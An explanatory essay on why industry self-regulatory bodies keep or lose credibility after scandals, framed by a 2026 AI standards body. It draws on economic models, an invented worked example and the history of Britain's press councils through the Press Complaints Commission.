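# Why industry self-regulation bodies lose or keep credibility after scandals

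## What a self-regulatory body does and what a scandal tests

A self-regulatory body is an organisation that an industry sets up and pays for to write rules for its members and judge whether they keep them. British newspapers have had several since 1953. American nuclear operators founded one after the accident at Three Mile Island, and chemical companies, stockbrokers and egg producers have run schemes of their own. Industries tend to promise self-regulation when a scandal has angered the public and a new law looks likely. Some of these bodies collapsed at the next scandal, while others have lasted for decades.

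AI companies reached the same point in the autumn of 2026. On 15 September, two months after a serious security incident involving OpenAI's AI agents, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month the three companies were proceeding without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Any such plan has a long-standing problem, which is that the members pay the people whose job is to catch them. Credibility is outsiders' belief that the body will, despite this, find and punish misconduct by its own members. Those outsiders include the public, legislators, courts and insurers.

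### From a promise to a law

In *Techniques of Regulation*, a chapter of the 2012 report on his public inquiry into the British press, Lord Justice Leveson described regulation as a continuum with many stopping points, rather than the choice between self-regulation and a state regulator that people often assume. Even at the end of the continuum with no special rules, general law applies. For example, prosecutors charged journalists who hacked phones under an ordinary statute on intercepting communications.

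A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a single company makes without any law obliging it to. Six technology companies made one in September 2026, when they signed a White House accord on AI safety. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. In December, each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

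A promise of this kind depends on what happens inside the company. The Leveson Inquiry thought that internal culture and controls probably shape how staff behave more than anything else does. The News of the World, a Sunday paper, closed over phone hacking even though its formal governance was, the inquiry found, effectively the same as that of its sister titles and close to the best in the industry.

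An industry code, the next form of self-regulation, is a set of common rules that competing firms agree to follow, often with a badge for those who do. A complaints body adds someone to judge breaches. For example, the Press Complaints Commission, the British newspapers' body at the time of the inquiry, left papers to police themselves and responded when someone complained. Nobody outside its membership checked its standards, and papers faced no consequences for staying out.

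Under supervised self-regulation, a government agency approves the body's rules and can overrule or replace it. The standard example is FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the AI companies also use FINRA as their model, although their plan omits the supervisor. British documents usually speak of "co-regulation", a looser term for any self-regulation with an outside incentive, overseer or backstop. In a note reprinted in the Communications Committee's *Media convergence* (2013), Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, argues that pure self-regulation is unlikely to work once the public interest and the firms' commercial interests diverge. Co-regulation also struggles in that situation, but less, because the outside authority forces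 the firms to settle the problem or face a penalty.

At the far end, the state writes the rules and enforces them itself. Three bills under discussion in the US Congress in December 2026 would move advanced AI towards that end. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because government evaluators would test models against standards the government sets. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would have independent organisations do the checking, and FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards.

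Definitions of self-regulation vary. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the British government, counts the General Medical Council as an example. The Leveson Inquiry did not, because the council's power to stop a doctor practising comes from an Act of Parliament. Leveson's distinction is more useful for thinking about scandals, because a doctor cannot escape the council by resigning from it, whereas a newspaper could leave the Press Complaints Commission.

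### Five design features

Official checklists for a good self-regulatory scheme overlap a great deal. Ofcom's *Criteria for promoting effective co and self-regulation* include participation, adequate funding and staff, credible sanctions and outside review. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) stresses the strength of the commitments, the share of the industry that makes them, and the consequences of breaking them.

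- Independence is the distance between the industry and the people who write the rules and decide cases. An independent member is a board or panel member with no material tie to the industry (older press documents say "lay member"). On the seven-person steering committee of the US Cosmetic Ingredient Review, which the cosmetics trade association funds, a dermatologist, a toxicologist and a consumer representative sit under the association's own president, according to the OECD.
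- Funding matters because whoever pays may be able to stop paying. Many bodies charge members a levy, a fee that covers the running costs. When British charities replaced their failed fundraising watchdog, the reformers brought in a levy to answer worries about conflicts of interest, as McEntaggart and colleagues recount.
- Sanctions are the penalties a body can impose, from a published criticism to a fine or expulsion. British pub companies adopted codes on the treatment of their tenants, but there was little effective sanction for a company that refused to comply.
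- Coverage is the share of the industry that the body binds, and above all whether it binds the largest and riskiest firms. The British Lion mark, a safety scheme that egg producers launched in 1998 after a salmonella scare, covers around 85% of British eggs.
- A statutory backstop is a law, or a believable threat of one, that takes effect if self-regulation fails. Behind the Advertising Standards Authority, which handles complaints about British advertisements, stood the Office of Fair Trading, with legal powers over misleading print advertising that it used only when the authority referred a case.

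These features depend on one another. The Leveson Inquiry observed that self-regulatory bodies tend to have few sanctions besides expulsion, which does a firm little harm unless a backstop regulator then oversees it. Stronger penalties are not always available. Andrew King, a business professor, warns in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that competitors who punish one another may break antitrust law.

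Strict rules can also deter firms from joining. Founders may have to weaken the rules to recruit enough members, a risk the OECD lists among the challenges of self-regulation. Weaker rules can still make sense if small improvements at many firms add up to more than large improvements at a few. A trade association of British vehicle repairers instead accepts only about a third of applicants, and McEntaggart and colleagues credit this selectiveness for much of its code's apparent success.

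### Trust and conduct can move apart

Credibility, meaning outsiders' belief in a self-regulatory body, is not a reliable measure of the body's performance. Performance depends on conduct, such as whether there is less pollution, fewer accidents or fewer invented stories. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of how the two can differ.

Chemical companies created the programme after the 1984 accident in Bhopal, India. It began with codes of practice but no effective outside inspection and no means of punishing firms that ignored the codes. In a 1999 study, King and Michael Lenox found that participating companies had worse environmental performance than non-participants and were cutting their toxic emissions more slowly. Yet other research by King and his colleagues suggests that the programme eased public concern about chemical production and so raised chemical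 firms' share prices. Together, the findings show that the public can be reassured without firms improving, and that a firm can profit from the reassurance alone, though they do not establish that share prices rose in the same years that emissions cuts lagged.

The opposite case is harder to document, because a body that improves conduct out of sight leaves outsiders with little to go on. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island, comes close. It recorded its members' safety performance and discussed the results in closed groups, praising the good plants and shaming the bad ones. Joseph Rees, who studied it in detail in 1994, concluded that the pressure worked, as McEntaggart and colleagues report. Someone on the outside could reasonably have distrusted an arrangement like that while the plants were getting safer. (Rees doubted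 that the secrecy was necessary. He gave the credit to the group's organisation and leadership.)

One reason for the gap is that firms that join a scheme for their reputation have most reason to improve what the public can see. McEntaggart and colleagues describe a study by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash in which adopting a voluntary environmental programme was associated with some reduction in air pollution but no significant reduction in water pollution. Potoski and Prakash guessed that firms get less credit for cleaning up water pollution because it is less visible.

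A scandal closes the gap abruptly, because outsiders learn of conduct that the body either did not know about or did not act on. People then want to know why the body missed it, and whether it will now punish a member whose fees it needs. The test is hardest where the victims are not the industry's customers, because market pressure then does little to help the body maintain standards. Buyers who get bad service can go elsewhere, which gives firms a reason to keep standards up. But the people newspapers injure are mostly those they write about, rather than their readers. Editors told the Leveson Inquiry that continued sales proved the public was satisfied, and the inquiry replied that the injured people had no voice in that transaction.

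### Four signs of credibility after a scandal

Nobody can observe belief directly, but four things are visible from outside.

The first test is whether members stay. When a large firm leaves, the body loses both coverage and income. But a firm's decision to stay is weaker evidence about the body's credibility than a decision to leave, because firms will happily stay in a body that requires nothing of them.

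Legislators' restraint is another sign. In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed rules against "bill shock", meaning unexpectedly large phone bills. It shelved them after the wireless industry moved to revise its own code, but reserved the right to act if companies did not comply, according to the OECD. By contrast, British pub companies missed a government deadline, made no progress when given another chance, and became subject to the Pubs Code Regulations 2016. Restraint is also an ambiguous sign, because a legislature may hold back because it trusts the body, or because it is busy, divided or heavily lobbied.

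Courts, insurers and public agencies give a better indication of a body's credibility when they rely on its findings, because they bear the consequences if those findings are wrong. The vehicle repairers' register is aimed at this audience, since the trade's customers are often insurance companies. The egg producers won a rarer endorsement, and about as strong a one as a scheme can hope for, because a public agency put its own name behind the industry's inspections. In 2017 the Food Standards Agency changed its official advice to say that raw or lightly cooked eggs were safe for people vulnerable to infection, provided that the eggs came from the Lion scheme.

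Finally, there is public trust, which surveys can measure. McEntaggart and colleagues cite figures from 2018 showing that 83% of British consumers strongly associated the Lion mark with a guarantee of quality, and 70% recognised the eggs as safer than others. People can only have this kind of trust in a scheme if they have heard of it. A French food safety programme gave its members a logo that other businesses recognised but shoppers did not, so members could not charge more for their products.

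### What case histories leave open

Most of what is known about self-regulatory bodies comes from case histories, which are not a fair sample. Journalists and judges investigate the bodies that have had scandals. A body that prevents misconduct prompts no inquiry, and to outsiders it looks the same as one that has been lucky. Collections by official bodies can have the opposite bias. The OECD assembled 23 case studies from material that governments, businesses and others supplied. Most had no independent evaluation, and the collection leaves out areas where self-regulation did not work. Reading more case histories of either kind does not remove the bias.

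Self-regulatory bodies also often change several design features at once. After King and Lenox published their criticism, the chemical industry changed Responsible Care's leadership, brought in outside verification and built a system for disciplining members. King's later research suggests that the changes helped, but we cannot separate the effect of verification from the effect of discipline by studying that one programme. British charities also changed their regulator's funding and strengthened its links with statutory regulators in the same reform.

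Comparing two industries has the same weakness. The pub companies failed to reform after the government explicitly threatened them with legislation, while the egg producers succeeded after it publicised its worries without an explicit threat. This doesn't show that threats are useless, and is compatible with almost any theory about them, because the industries differed in other ways. Egg producers were also losing customers, and their scheme required hens to be vaccinated and had regular independent audits, while the pub companies' codes had few measures to support them.

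Other kinds of evidence fill some of these gaps. With an economic model, researchers can change one feature, hold the others fixed and work out what self-interested firms would do, though the result depends on the model's assumptions. Statistical studies compare many firms inside and outside a scheme, including firms that never made the news, but firms choose whether to join, so members may have differed from the start. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers assign the conditions, but the settings are much simpler than a real industry. Experiments are also scarce. McEntaggart and colleagues reviewed about 100 sources and found only one, which tested whether the threat of outside punishment makes a self-regulator stricter. Surveys measure trust directly, but what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they do. For AI companies, whose promises are only a few years old,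 researchers have begun to score each commitment against the public record of what the company did, though this method can give credit only for what companies disclose.

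## Economic models of when an industry polices itself

Economists who model self-regulation usually assume that firms care only about profit, and ask when such firms would pay somebody to catch them breaking rules. The answer depends on what the firms fear, which may be a rival's accident, a new law, a leaked secret or a government inspector.

### One firm's accident, every firm's loss

When one supplier's spinach turned out to be contaminated, sales of all salad products fell. King, Lenox and Michael Barnett called this kind of problem a "reputation commons", by analogy with a fishery that any user can damage for everyone else. Barnett and King restate the argument in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), which assumes that outsiders cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, or find it easier to punish them all. For example, the US government could not work out which companies had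 contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged every chemical producer a fee towards the clean-up. A careful firm can then lose money through a rival's carelessness, which gives it a reason to want an industry body that polices the rival.

Barnett and King tested the premise by studying how 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of firms that were not responsible. Before the Bhopal disaster, an accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. The drop was about 1.1% in the five years after Bhopal, and almost zero once Responsible Care was running. Barnett and King also checked whether the drop had shrunk because Bhopal had faded from memory, and found that the time since the disaster had no significant effect.

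The benefit went to firms outside the programme as much as to its members. Any shared good invites this free riding, because each firm would rather let the others pay. *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) models the problem in an industry of identical firms. Each firm can pay a cost C to rule out an accident that would otherwise happen with probability P. A firm that doesn't pay expects to lose P × L in compensation, where L is its average legal bill after an accident, and every accident also damages the reputation of all the firms. So a firm pays for prevention only if C − P × L is smaller than the reputational loss it spares itself, ignoring the losses it spares its rivals.

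In Baniak and Grajzl's model, no firm takes care to prevent accidents if reputational damage is weak, and every firm does if it is strong. In between, some firms take care and others don't, even though the firms are identical. This happens because they assume that each further accident hurts the industry more than the last. A firm therefore gains most from taking care when many of its rivals don't, and once enough firms take care, the rest gain too little to do the same. If every accident did the same damage, this split would disappear.

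Real firms differ in size, which partly explains why shared bodies exist. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, suggests that large firms that depend heavily on the industry bear the cost because its bad reputation would hurt them most. In Responsible Care, these were companies such as Dow and DuPont, and the programme would probably have collapsed if they had left. Smaller firms could stay out because critics largely ignored them.

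Recruiting members creates a different problem. If outsiders treat membership as a sign of good conduct and nobody inspects the members, the firms with the worst records gain most by joining, which economists call adverse selection. There is also moral hazard, because members already protected by the scheme's reputation have less reason to spend money on good conduct. The pollution records of Responsible Care's members are consistent with both. Lenox concludes that a scheme has to inspect its members and expel those that fail, because a dirty firm gains little from joining a scheme that will expel it. Expulsion does not solve the free-rider problem, because free riders are not members.

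Size may also matter less than the quality of the worst firm. In *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, Fauchart and Cowan use the European chlorine industry to argue that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, one that depends on the poorest contributor. If so, leading companies achieve little by spending more on their own plants while one bad plant remains, and they would do better to spend the money on improving that plant.

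The shared-reputation model explains why firms would set up a body, but its larger gap is that it doesn't show the body would police anyone. Firms can also protect a reputation by reassuring people. Barnett and King suspect this happened in the chemical industry, where members gave thousands of plant tours and coordinated their response to accidents, but they did not measure the communication directly.

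### Just enough to keep a law away

A new law is a more definite threat to firms than a bad reputation. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how firms respond to this threat in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), and Lyon later explained the reasoning plainly in *‘Green’ Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003). The model assumes that political action is expensive for everyone involved, including the public. Campaigners will push for a law only if it would improve on the firms' present conduct by more than the campaign costs. Firms can therefore prevent the law by improving their conduct until the remaining gain is slightly too small to justify a campaign, and an industry that cares only about profit will improve no further.

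Lyon argues that the public is unlikely to lose by this. Campaigners who find the industry's efforts inadequate can still use the resources they saved to press for a law, perhaps a stronger one that builds on what the firms have already done. The argument is sound if campaigners know what the firms have done, but otherwise an industry can get the same protection with less effort by persuading people that the problem is solved. The model also implies that firms will do less where campaigning is hard, for example because the victims are scattered or poor.

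The model also treats the industry as a single actor, though some firms may want the law. DuPont was the world's leading producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and profit margins were low. In 1988 it volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Governments had agreed only to halve production by then, but in 1990 they tightened the agreement to a complete phase-out. DuPont gained more than any other company because it had a substantial lead in the alternatives. Lyon interprets its promise as a signal to regulators that a ban would be affordable. A voluntary commitment by one company can therefore make a law more likely, even though industry-wide efforts are usually meant to prevent one.

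### Why a body might hide what it finds

Neither model deals much with what the body does when it catches a member. The Chilean economist Javier Núñez has studied this problem in several papers. In Núñez Errázuriz (2000), *A Repeated Game of Self Regulation*, members sell a service that customers cannot judge even after buying it, as is often true of legal advice or car repairs. The body decides how closely to supervise its members, and the members decide how much to cheat. Customers see neither choice and learn of a fraud only if it becomes public. They then take some of their business elsewhere, either permanently or for a fixed period.

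Customers in this model react the same way whether the body announces a fraud or someone leaks it. The body therefore never announces fraud, because doing so makes punishment certain, while staying silent leaves a chance of avoiding it. The body may promise to publish what it finds, but customers have no reason to believe the promise.

The body may still supervise, since supervision deters fraud and so leaves less to leak. Let c be the extra cost of close supervision in each period, and D the extra income that customers' trust brings. Let g be the chance that a fraud the body has discovered leaks out, and d the weight the body gives to the next period compared with this one (between 0 and 1). Finally, let p₁ be the chance that the body discovers a fraud under lax supervision, and p₂ the chance under close supervision. The body prefers close supervision only if

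c < D × g × d × (p₁ − p₂) / (1 − d × (1 − g × p₁))

If nothing ever leaks, g and the right-hand side are both zero, and no self-regulation body would pay for close supervision. p₁ must also be larger than p₂, which means supervision must deter so much fraud that the body discovers less of it despite looking harder. Núñez Errázuriz warns that this second condition may not hold in practice.

Even when the condition holds, there is another stable outcome in which customers expect no supervision and pay less as a result, which leaves the body with no reputation worth protecting. A body that has lost the public's trust can get stuck there, because nobody can observe its efforts to supervise. Some frauds also become public even when supervision is close, so a scandal is weak evidence that a body was lax. Customers in the model know that these cases are bad luck, but they must punish the body anyway,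 or it would have no reason to stay careful.

In other versions of Núñez's model, customers may also learn from a disclosure, but they can interpret it in two ways. It may show that the body is vigilant, or that its members are so corrupt that even a lax body could not miss the fraud. In *Can self regulation work?* (Nunez, 2007), the body discloses fraud only if doing so improves its reputation, and in that case members can bribe it to keep quiet. Even so, the model has less fraud with a bribed body than with no body.

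Lima and Núñez (2015), in *Does self-regulation work?*, tested two readings of a disclosure, as a sign of vigilance or of laxity, on students at the University of Chile. Some students played an organisation, either vigilant or lax, that sometimes found its members giving poor service and could disclose it. Others played the public and guessed which type they faced. The organisation earned more when the public guessed "vigilant". In some sessions, everyone knew that vigilant organisations found poor service 80% of the time and lax ones 20% of the time. If the two types are equally common and both disclose, the probability that a disclosure comes from a vigilant organisation is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. Organisations in these sessions disclosed 88% of what they found. When the experimenters swapped the two rates, that probability fell to 20%, and organisations disclosed only 35%.

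A real public doesn't know the rates. In sessions where Lima and Núñez withheld them, the organisations at first disclosed about three quarters of what they found. But the players acting as the public disagreed about what a disclosure meant, so the incentive to be open was weak and ambiguous.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures and changes one of Núñez's assumptions. Suppose a body has found a serious breach by a member. Publishing it will cost the members 10 in fines and lost business. Hiding it costs nothing if the breach stays secret, but 40 if it comes out, because the public will then be angry about the concealment as well as the breach. If the chance of exposure is p, hiding costs 40 × p on average, so publishing is cheaper only when p is above one in four.

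If the chance of exposure is 15%, the body loses an average of 6 by hiding, so it keeps quiet. If a newspaper then assigns investigative reporters to the industry and the chance rises to 30%, the average loss rises to 12 and the body does better to publish. Whistleblower protection would work the same way.

A statutory backstop increases the loss from an exposed cover-up. If exposure would also bring a law that costs the members a further 60, their loss rises from 40 to 100, and publishing, which costs them 10, is cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is above one in ten. The average cost of hiding is the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss, so deterrence depends on both, and even the harshest law will not deter a body that is certain nobody will find out.

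The result depends on an admitted breach bringing a smaller loss (10) than a concealed breach that is exposed (40). In Núñez's model, customers punish a breach equally however they learn of it, which is like setting both losses to 10. Hiding the breach then has a lower expected loss than admitting it, unless exposure is certain. People who run a self-regulatory body therefore have a reason to be open only if outsiders punish an admitted breach less than a concealed one.

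The example also assumes that the members share all losses as a single group. The 10 may fall mainly on one large firm that pays much of the levy and can threaten to leave, while the 40 would be spread over everyone. The body might then hide the breach even when publishing is better for the industry as a whole. Professional pride can favour publishing, because an investigator may prefer to resign rather than help hide a breach. The resignation would be a loss that the example leaves out, and having such an investigator also makes exposure more likely.

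### When a government can step in

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an industry body that chooses how often to investigate its members for fraud and how heavily to punish them. The model was designed with American securities markets in mind, where the government delegates some of its work to such bodies. The body aims to make its members as well off as possible, so it investigates less often than customers would choose. Lax enforcement also gives members market power, even though they compete with one another. This is plausibly because customers who know that checks are rare must pay members enough to make honesty worthwhile, and competition cannot remove that premium.

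If the government can also enforce the rules itself, the self-regulatory body in the model becomes stricter, but only enough to keep the government from acting. This resembles pre-emption, except that the government can already act without a campaign or new law. If the model is right, an overseer that never intervenes may still have a large effect, so its lack of interventions is not a reason to abolish it. The laboratory experiment in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* supported the model's predictions, including that oversight can offset most of the members' market power even when the government is less efficient than the body.

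The effect of government oversight also depends on what the agency examines. Núñez Errázuriz distinguishes an agency that examines the self-regulatory body's files from one that inspects firms directly. Examining the files makes it more likely that fraud the body has discovered will become public, which gives the body more reason to supervise, provided that supervision deters enough fraud. The body might even welcome this, because customers can then trust a clean record. Inspecting firms directly reduces fraud if the body was not supervising them, but a body that was already supervising may do less because the government's inspectors now deter fraud for it.

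Customers can become less vigilant in the same way. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) compares investigations with a cruder penalty, in which customers take their business away from an agent who performs badly. It finds that a self-regulatory body's investigations can displace this penalty, leaving members better off and their customers worse off than if the body did not exist. So a weak body can do harm, which one would not expect from the comparison with no body in Núñez's 2007 model.

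All of this requires a government that would act if the body fell short. An agency that is captured by the industry or has no staff sets no minimum for the body to meet.

### Climbing the pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) is more a strategy for regulators than a mathematical model, and it drops the assumption that everyone acts only for profit. Some managers comply because they think they should, others because they have weighed the penalty, and the same manager may act on either motive at different times. Punishing managers who are willing to comply wastes money and makes them resentful, while relying on persuasion alone lets those who respond only to penalties take advantage.

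In an enforcement pyramid, a regulator starts at the wide base, with advice and persuasion. It moves up only if the firm doesn't respond, through warning letters and civil penalties to prosecution, suspension and finally the loss of the firm's licence. When the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the base, because a firm that knows it could face severe penalties for refusing to cooperate has a reason to settle early.

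Ayres and Braithwaite describe a similar pyramid for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the base. Above it is enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules and the government approves and enforces them, followed by ordinary state regulation. The pyramid adds to Leveson's continuum the idea that an industry can lose the right to regulate itself and later earn it back.

The strategy depends on having a usable step at every level. A self-regulatory body that can only criticise or expel members lacks the middle of the pyramid, and members may reasonably doubt that it will go straight from criticism to expulsion. A threat of closure is believable against a small broker but much less so against a company that millions of people rely on.

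### Threats that fade

Members have to judge whether legislators will carry out a threat, and their judgement changes with experience. In the same invented example, a cover-up has a 15% chance of exposure. An exposed cover-up costs 40, plus 60 if legislators respond with a law. The table shows what happens as members come to doubt that legislators will pass one.

| Chance of a law after exposure, as members see it | Average cost of an exposed cover-up | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
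|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100 | 15 | Publish, at 10 |
| One in two | 70 | 10.5 | Publish, at 10 |
| One in ten | 46 | 6.9 | Hide |
| None | 40 | 6 | Hide |

When legislators threaten a law and then retreat, members move down this table, and that alone is enough for the body to stop publishing. In practice the body would probably decline more gradually, because it can cut inspections and leave posts unfilled a little at a time. Outsiders may not notice until the next scandal, when anger makes campaigning easier and legislators threaten again. Members who have seen one threat lapse have reason to take the next one less seriously, so repeated threats, such as those made to British newspapers, should bring shorter periods of effort unless legislators eventually pass a law.

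None of the five models contains this whole cycle, but parts of it follow from them. In Núñez Errázuriz's model, the body supervises more closely when customers stay away longer after a fraud, so a public that forgets quickly gets less supervision. Lyon describes how a soft alternative can weaken the threat of legislation. The Clinton administration proposed an energy tax early in 1993, abandoned it by June after fierce resistance, and later that year offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. A firm that expects such an offer if a proposed law fails has more reason to fight the law and less reason to regulate itself in the meantime. However, staff who believe in their work may keep standards up long after the threat has gone, and a model in which only profit matters leaves this out.

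Finally, some scandals are so large that bigger fines can't deter a body from hiding them. Baniak and Grajzl note that firms often pay less than the harm they cause, because the law caps their liability or they run out of money. Suppose that the members' assets are worth 200, and the body discovers a breach so grave that publishing it would cost them all of it. If the body hides the breach and is exposed, the members still can't lose more than 200, so hiding is better for them unless exposure is certain. A tougher backstop changes nothing because there is nothing left to take. The incentive to publish therefore fails for the breaches that the public would most want to know about. Prison for the people who concealed the breach might help, as might inspections early enough to prevent it.

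## The British press bodies that failed between 1953 and 2012

British newspaper owners set up self-regulatory bodies in 1953, 1963 and 1991, each time when a law to regulate the press looked possible. They replaced the first two after criticism from government inquiries, and the third collapsed over phone hacking in July 2011. No government passed such a law during this period, so the three bodies show how an industry behaves when politicians repeatedly threaten a statutory backstop but never provide one.

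### A council without outsiders

The first press body grew out of MPs' fear, after the Second World War, that a few owners were gaining control of the press. In 1947 the government appointed a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, to investigate. Irving (2012), in *The 1947-49 Royal Commission on the Press*, traces many of the complaints to journalists, whose union said the calibre of editors had declined. Ministers did not intend the inquiry to lead to a law. Harker, Street and Cross (2016), in *Moving in concentric circles*, found in Cabinet papers that Herbert Morrison, the deputy prime minister, had told colleagues beforehand that bad practices would stop once the inquiry publicised them.

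The Commission, which reported in 1949, thought newspapers had a commercial reason to behave badly, because a paper could not rise far above its readers' standards and might gain on its competitors by lowering its own. It rejected state control and asked the press to create a General Council of at least 25 people, about 20 per cent of whom, including the chairman, would be independent. As well as censuring bad conduct, the council would promote training, study the industry and lobby for it. That July, Morrison asked the Commons to welcome "all possible action on the part of the Press" on these proposals (Hansard, 1949).

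The owners resisted for four years, then gave way in 1953 after the MP C. J. Simmons introduced a bill for statutory regulation. Simmons withdrew the bill with a warning to the press, according to Press Gazette's *From the Royal Commission to Leveson* (2012), which reprints a statement from the campaign group Hacked Off. The owners conceded less than the Commission had asked for. O'Malley points out in *Seventy years and counting* that the new General Council of the Press had no independent members. Owners and editors held most of the seats, and journalists held the rest. The owners paid for the Council, which took complaints only from people directly affected by a story. It could criticise a paper but could not impose any other penalty.

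Economic problems in the industry, rather than a scandal about reporting, ended this council. By 1961 seventeen newspapers had closed since the first Commission's report, and rival groups wanted to take over the publisher Odhams. The government appointed a second Royal Commission to examine only the economics of the industry. Harker and colleagues note that this Commission criticised the council for spending nearly all its time on professional standards, when research into the industry might have warned of the closures. The Commission also noted that the council lacked independent members. In 1962 it recommended a time limit, after which the government would legislate for a statutory body that could charge the industry a levy.

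The owners acted within a year of the deadline being proposed, after fourteen years of requests had failed. In July 1963 the council became the Press Council, with a retired judge, Lord Devlin, as chairman and independent members in a fifth of the seats. The owners gave up little, though, because the industry kept the other seats and still controlled the money.

### What the Press Council refused to do

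Lord Devlin was an active chairman, and for a time the reform seemed to work. But papers were reluctant to print the council's criticisms of them, and O'Malley lists bad episodes it did not prevent. Those in 1966 included insensitive coverage of the disaster at Aberfan, where coal waste slid onto a Welsh village, and payments by the News of the World to witnesses in a murder trial. By 1968 Devlin was reminding editors that the council was their alternative to regulation by law.

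Two more inquiries tried to persuade the Press Council to reform. In 1972 a committee on privacy under Kenneth Younger asked it to give at least half its seats to independent members. In 1977 a third Royal Commission, appointed mainly because newspapers were in financial trouble, complained that the council had still not done this. The commission also wanted a written code, so that the public could judge papers by known standards. The council refused to draft one or to spend more on publicising its decisions.

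The 1977 Commission did not consider the council a failure, and observed that other countries had copied it. It considered giving the council power to fine papers but decided that fines would need a statute, which it called a "potentially dangerous weapon of control over the press". However, a self-regulatory body can fine its members without a statute if they have signed a contract that allows it, as British publishers did after 2012.

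Competition between the popular papers became fiercer in the 1980s. Elton John won a libel action over a story in The Sun about his private life. Journalists from the Sunday Sport got into the hospital room of the actor Gorden Kaye, who had just had brain surgery, and photographed him. Several MPs introduced bills on privacy or on a right of reply. In 1989 the government asked a committee under David Calcutt, a senior barrister, to examine press intrusion. It was the first government inquiry to focus mainly on the behaviour of the press.

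Calcutt's committee reported in June 1990 that the Press Council depended on publishers for money, took months over complaints and could only "encourage, exhort or censure". It also saw a conflict in having the same people defend press freedom and judge complaints against the press. The committee recommended abolishing the council.

### Eighteen months to prove itself

Calcutt offered the press one more chance to regulate itself. A new Press Complaints Commission would deal only with complaints, leave lobbying to others, and have 18 months to show that self-regulation could work. If it failed, it would be replaced by a statutory tribunal, which Calcutt had already described in detail, with the power to award compensation and stop a story before publication. Harker and colleagues call this a stiff test because misbehaviour by a few maverick papers would be enough for the Commission to fail.

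Shannon's *A Press Free and Responsible* describes an industry in a panic. A minority of editors wanted to ignore Calcutt and dare the government to legislate, but in October 1990 the trade paper UK Press Gazette urged everyone to make the best of "a bad job". Five publishers' associations created the Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF) to raise a levy, and the Commission began on 1 January 1991, according to the Leveson Inquiry's *Self-Regulation of the Press*. Calcutt had wanted the Commission to write its own code of practice, but the publishers gave that job to a committee of editors.

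Within 18 months the papers were full of the breakdown of the Prince and Princess of Wales's marriage. David Mellor, the minister who had earlier said the press was drinking in the "last chance saloon", asked Calcutt for a second report. In January 1993 Calcutt concluded that the Commission had failed. He said the industry had set it up, financed it, dominated it and written its code, and that it was time for the tribunal and a privacy law.

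By then the government was too weak to fight the newspapers. It had a tiny majority, the pound had been forced out of the European exchange-rate system, and Mellor had resigned after the press investigated his private life. Leading critics of self-regulation also disliked the tribunal, and a committee of MPs proposed a milder scheme with a statutory ombudsman. Plans for a privacy law continued until March 1994, when the prime minister, John Major, sent them back to be reconsidered. He later told the Leveson Inquiry that he had feared the papers' hostility would spread to his other policies. Stephen Dorrell, the minister who prepared the government's final announcement, remembered its conclusion as "we were going to do nothing in the least bad way". In July 1995 the government formally ruled out both the tribunal and the privacy law.

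The industry had meanwhile recruited Lord Wakeham, who had chaired the Cabinet committee that weakened the government's plans. He became chairman of the Press Complaints Commission in January 1995.

Harker and colleagues do not think the government wasted those years. While the threat lasted, the industry gave the Commission more money, set up a telephone hotline, tightened the rules on intrusive photographs and made the appointment of members more independent. Ministers also had a tactical reason to hold back the privacy law, because passing it would have left them with only the threat of a tribunal, which nobody believed any more. But the 1995 announcement removed the whole threat at once. As in the economic models, members who had watched the threat lapse then had less reason to make an effort.

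### Who held the money and the code

The Commission was the visible part of a larger system. PressBoF, whose members were all senior industry figures, raised the levy and appointed the Commission's chair. The code committee consisted entirely of serving editors and executives. Only the Commission, which judged complaints, had a majority of independent members. After a reform in 2003, it had ten independent members and seven editors. The independent members had to support self-regulation to be appointed. Wakeham said the newspapers had wanted a chairman "with a bit of clout" who could stop statutory control.

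PressBoF denied controlling anything and said it had never refused a request for more money. The Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and its Effectiveness*, the fullest study of the Commission's record, accepts that there is no sign of a refusal, but adopts the argument of Roy Greenslade, a journalism professor, that the funders never needed to intervene because the Commission's leaders knew whose money they depended on. The Commission had 16 staff, and its income did not rise in real terms in the five years to 2010, although its work grew.

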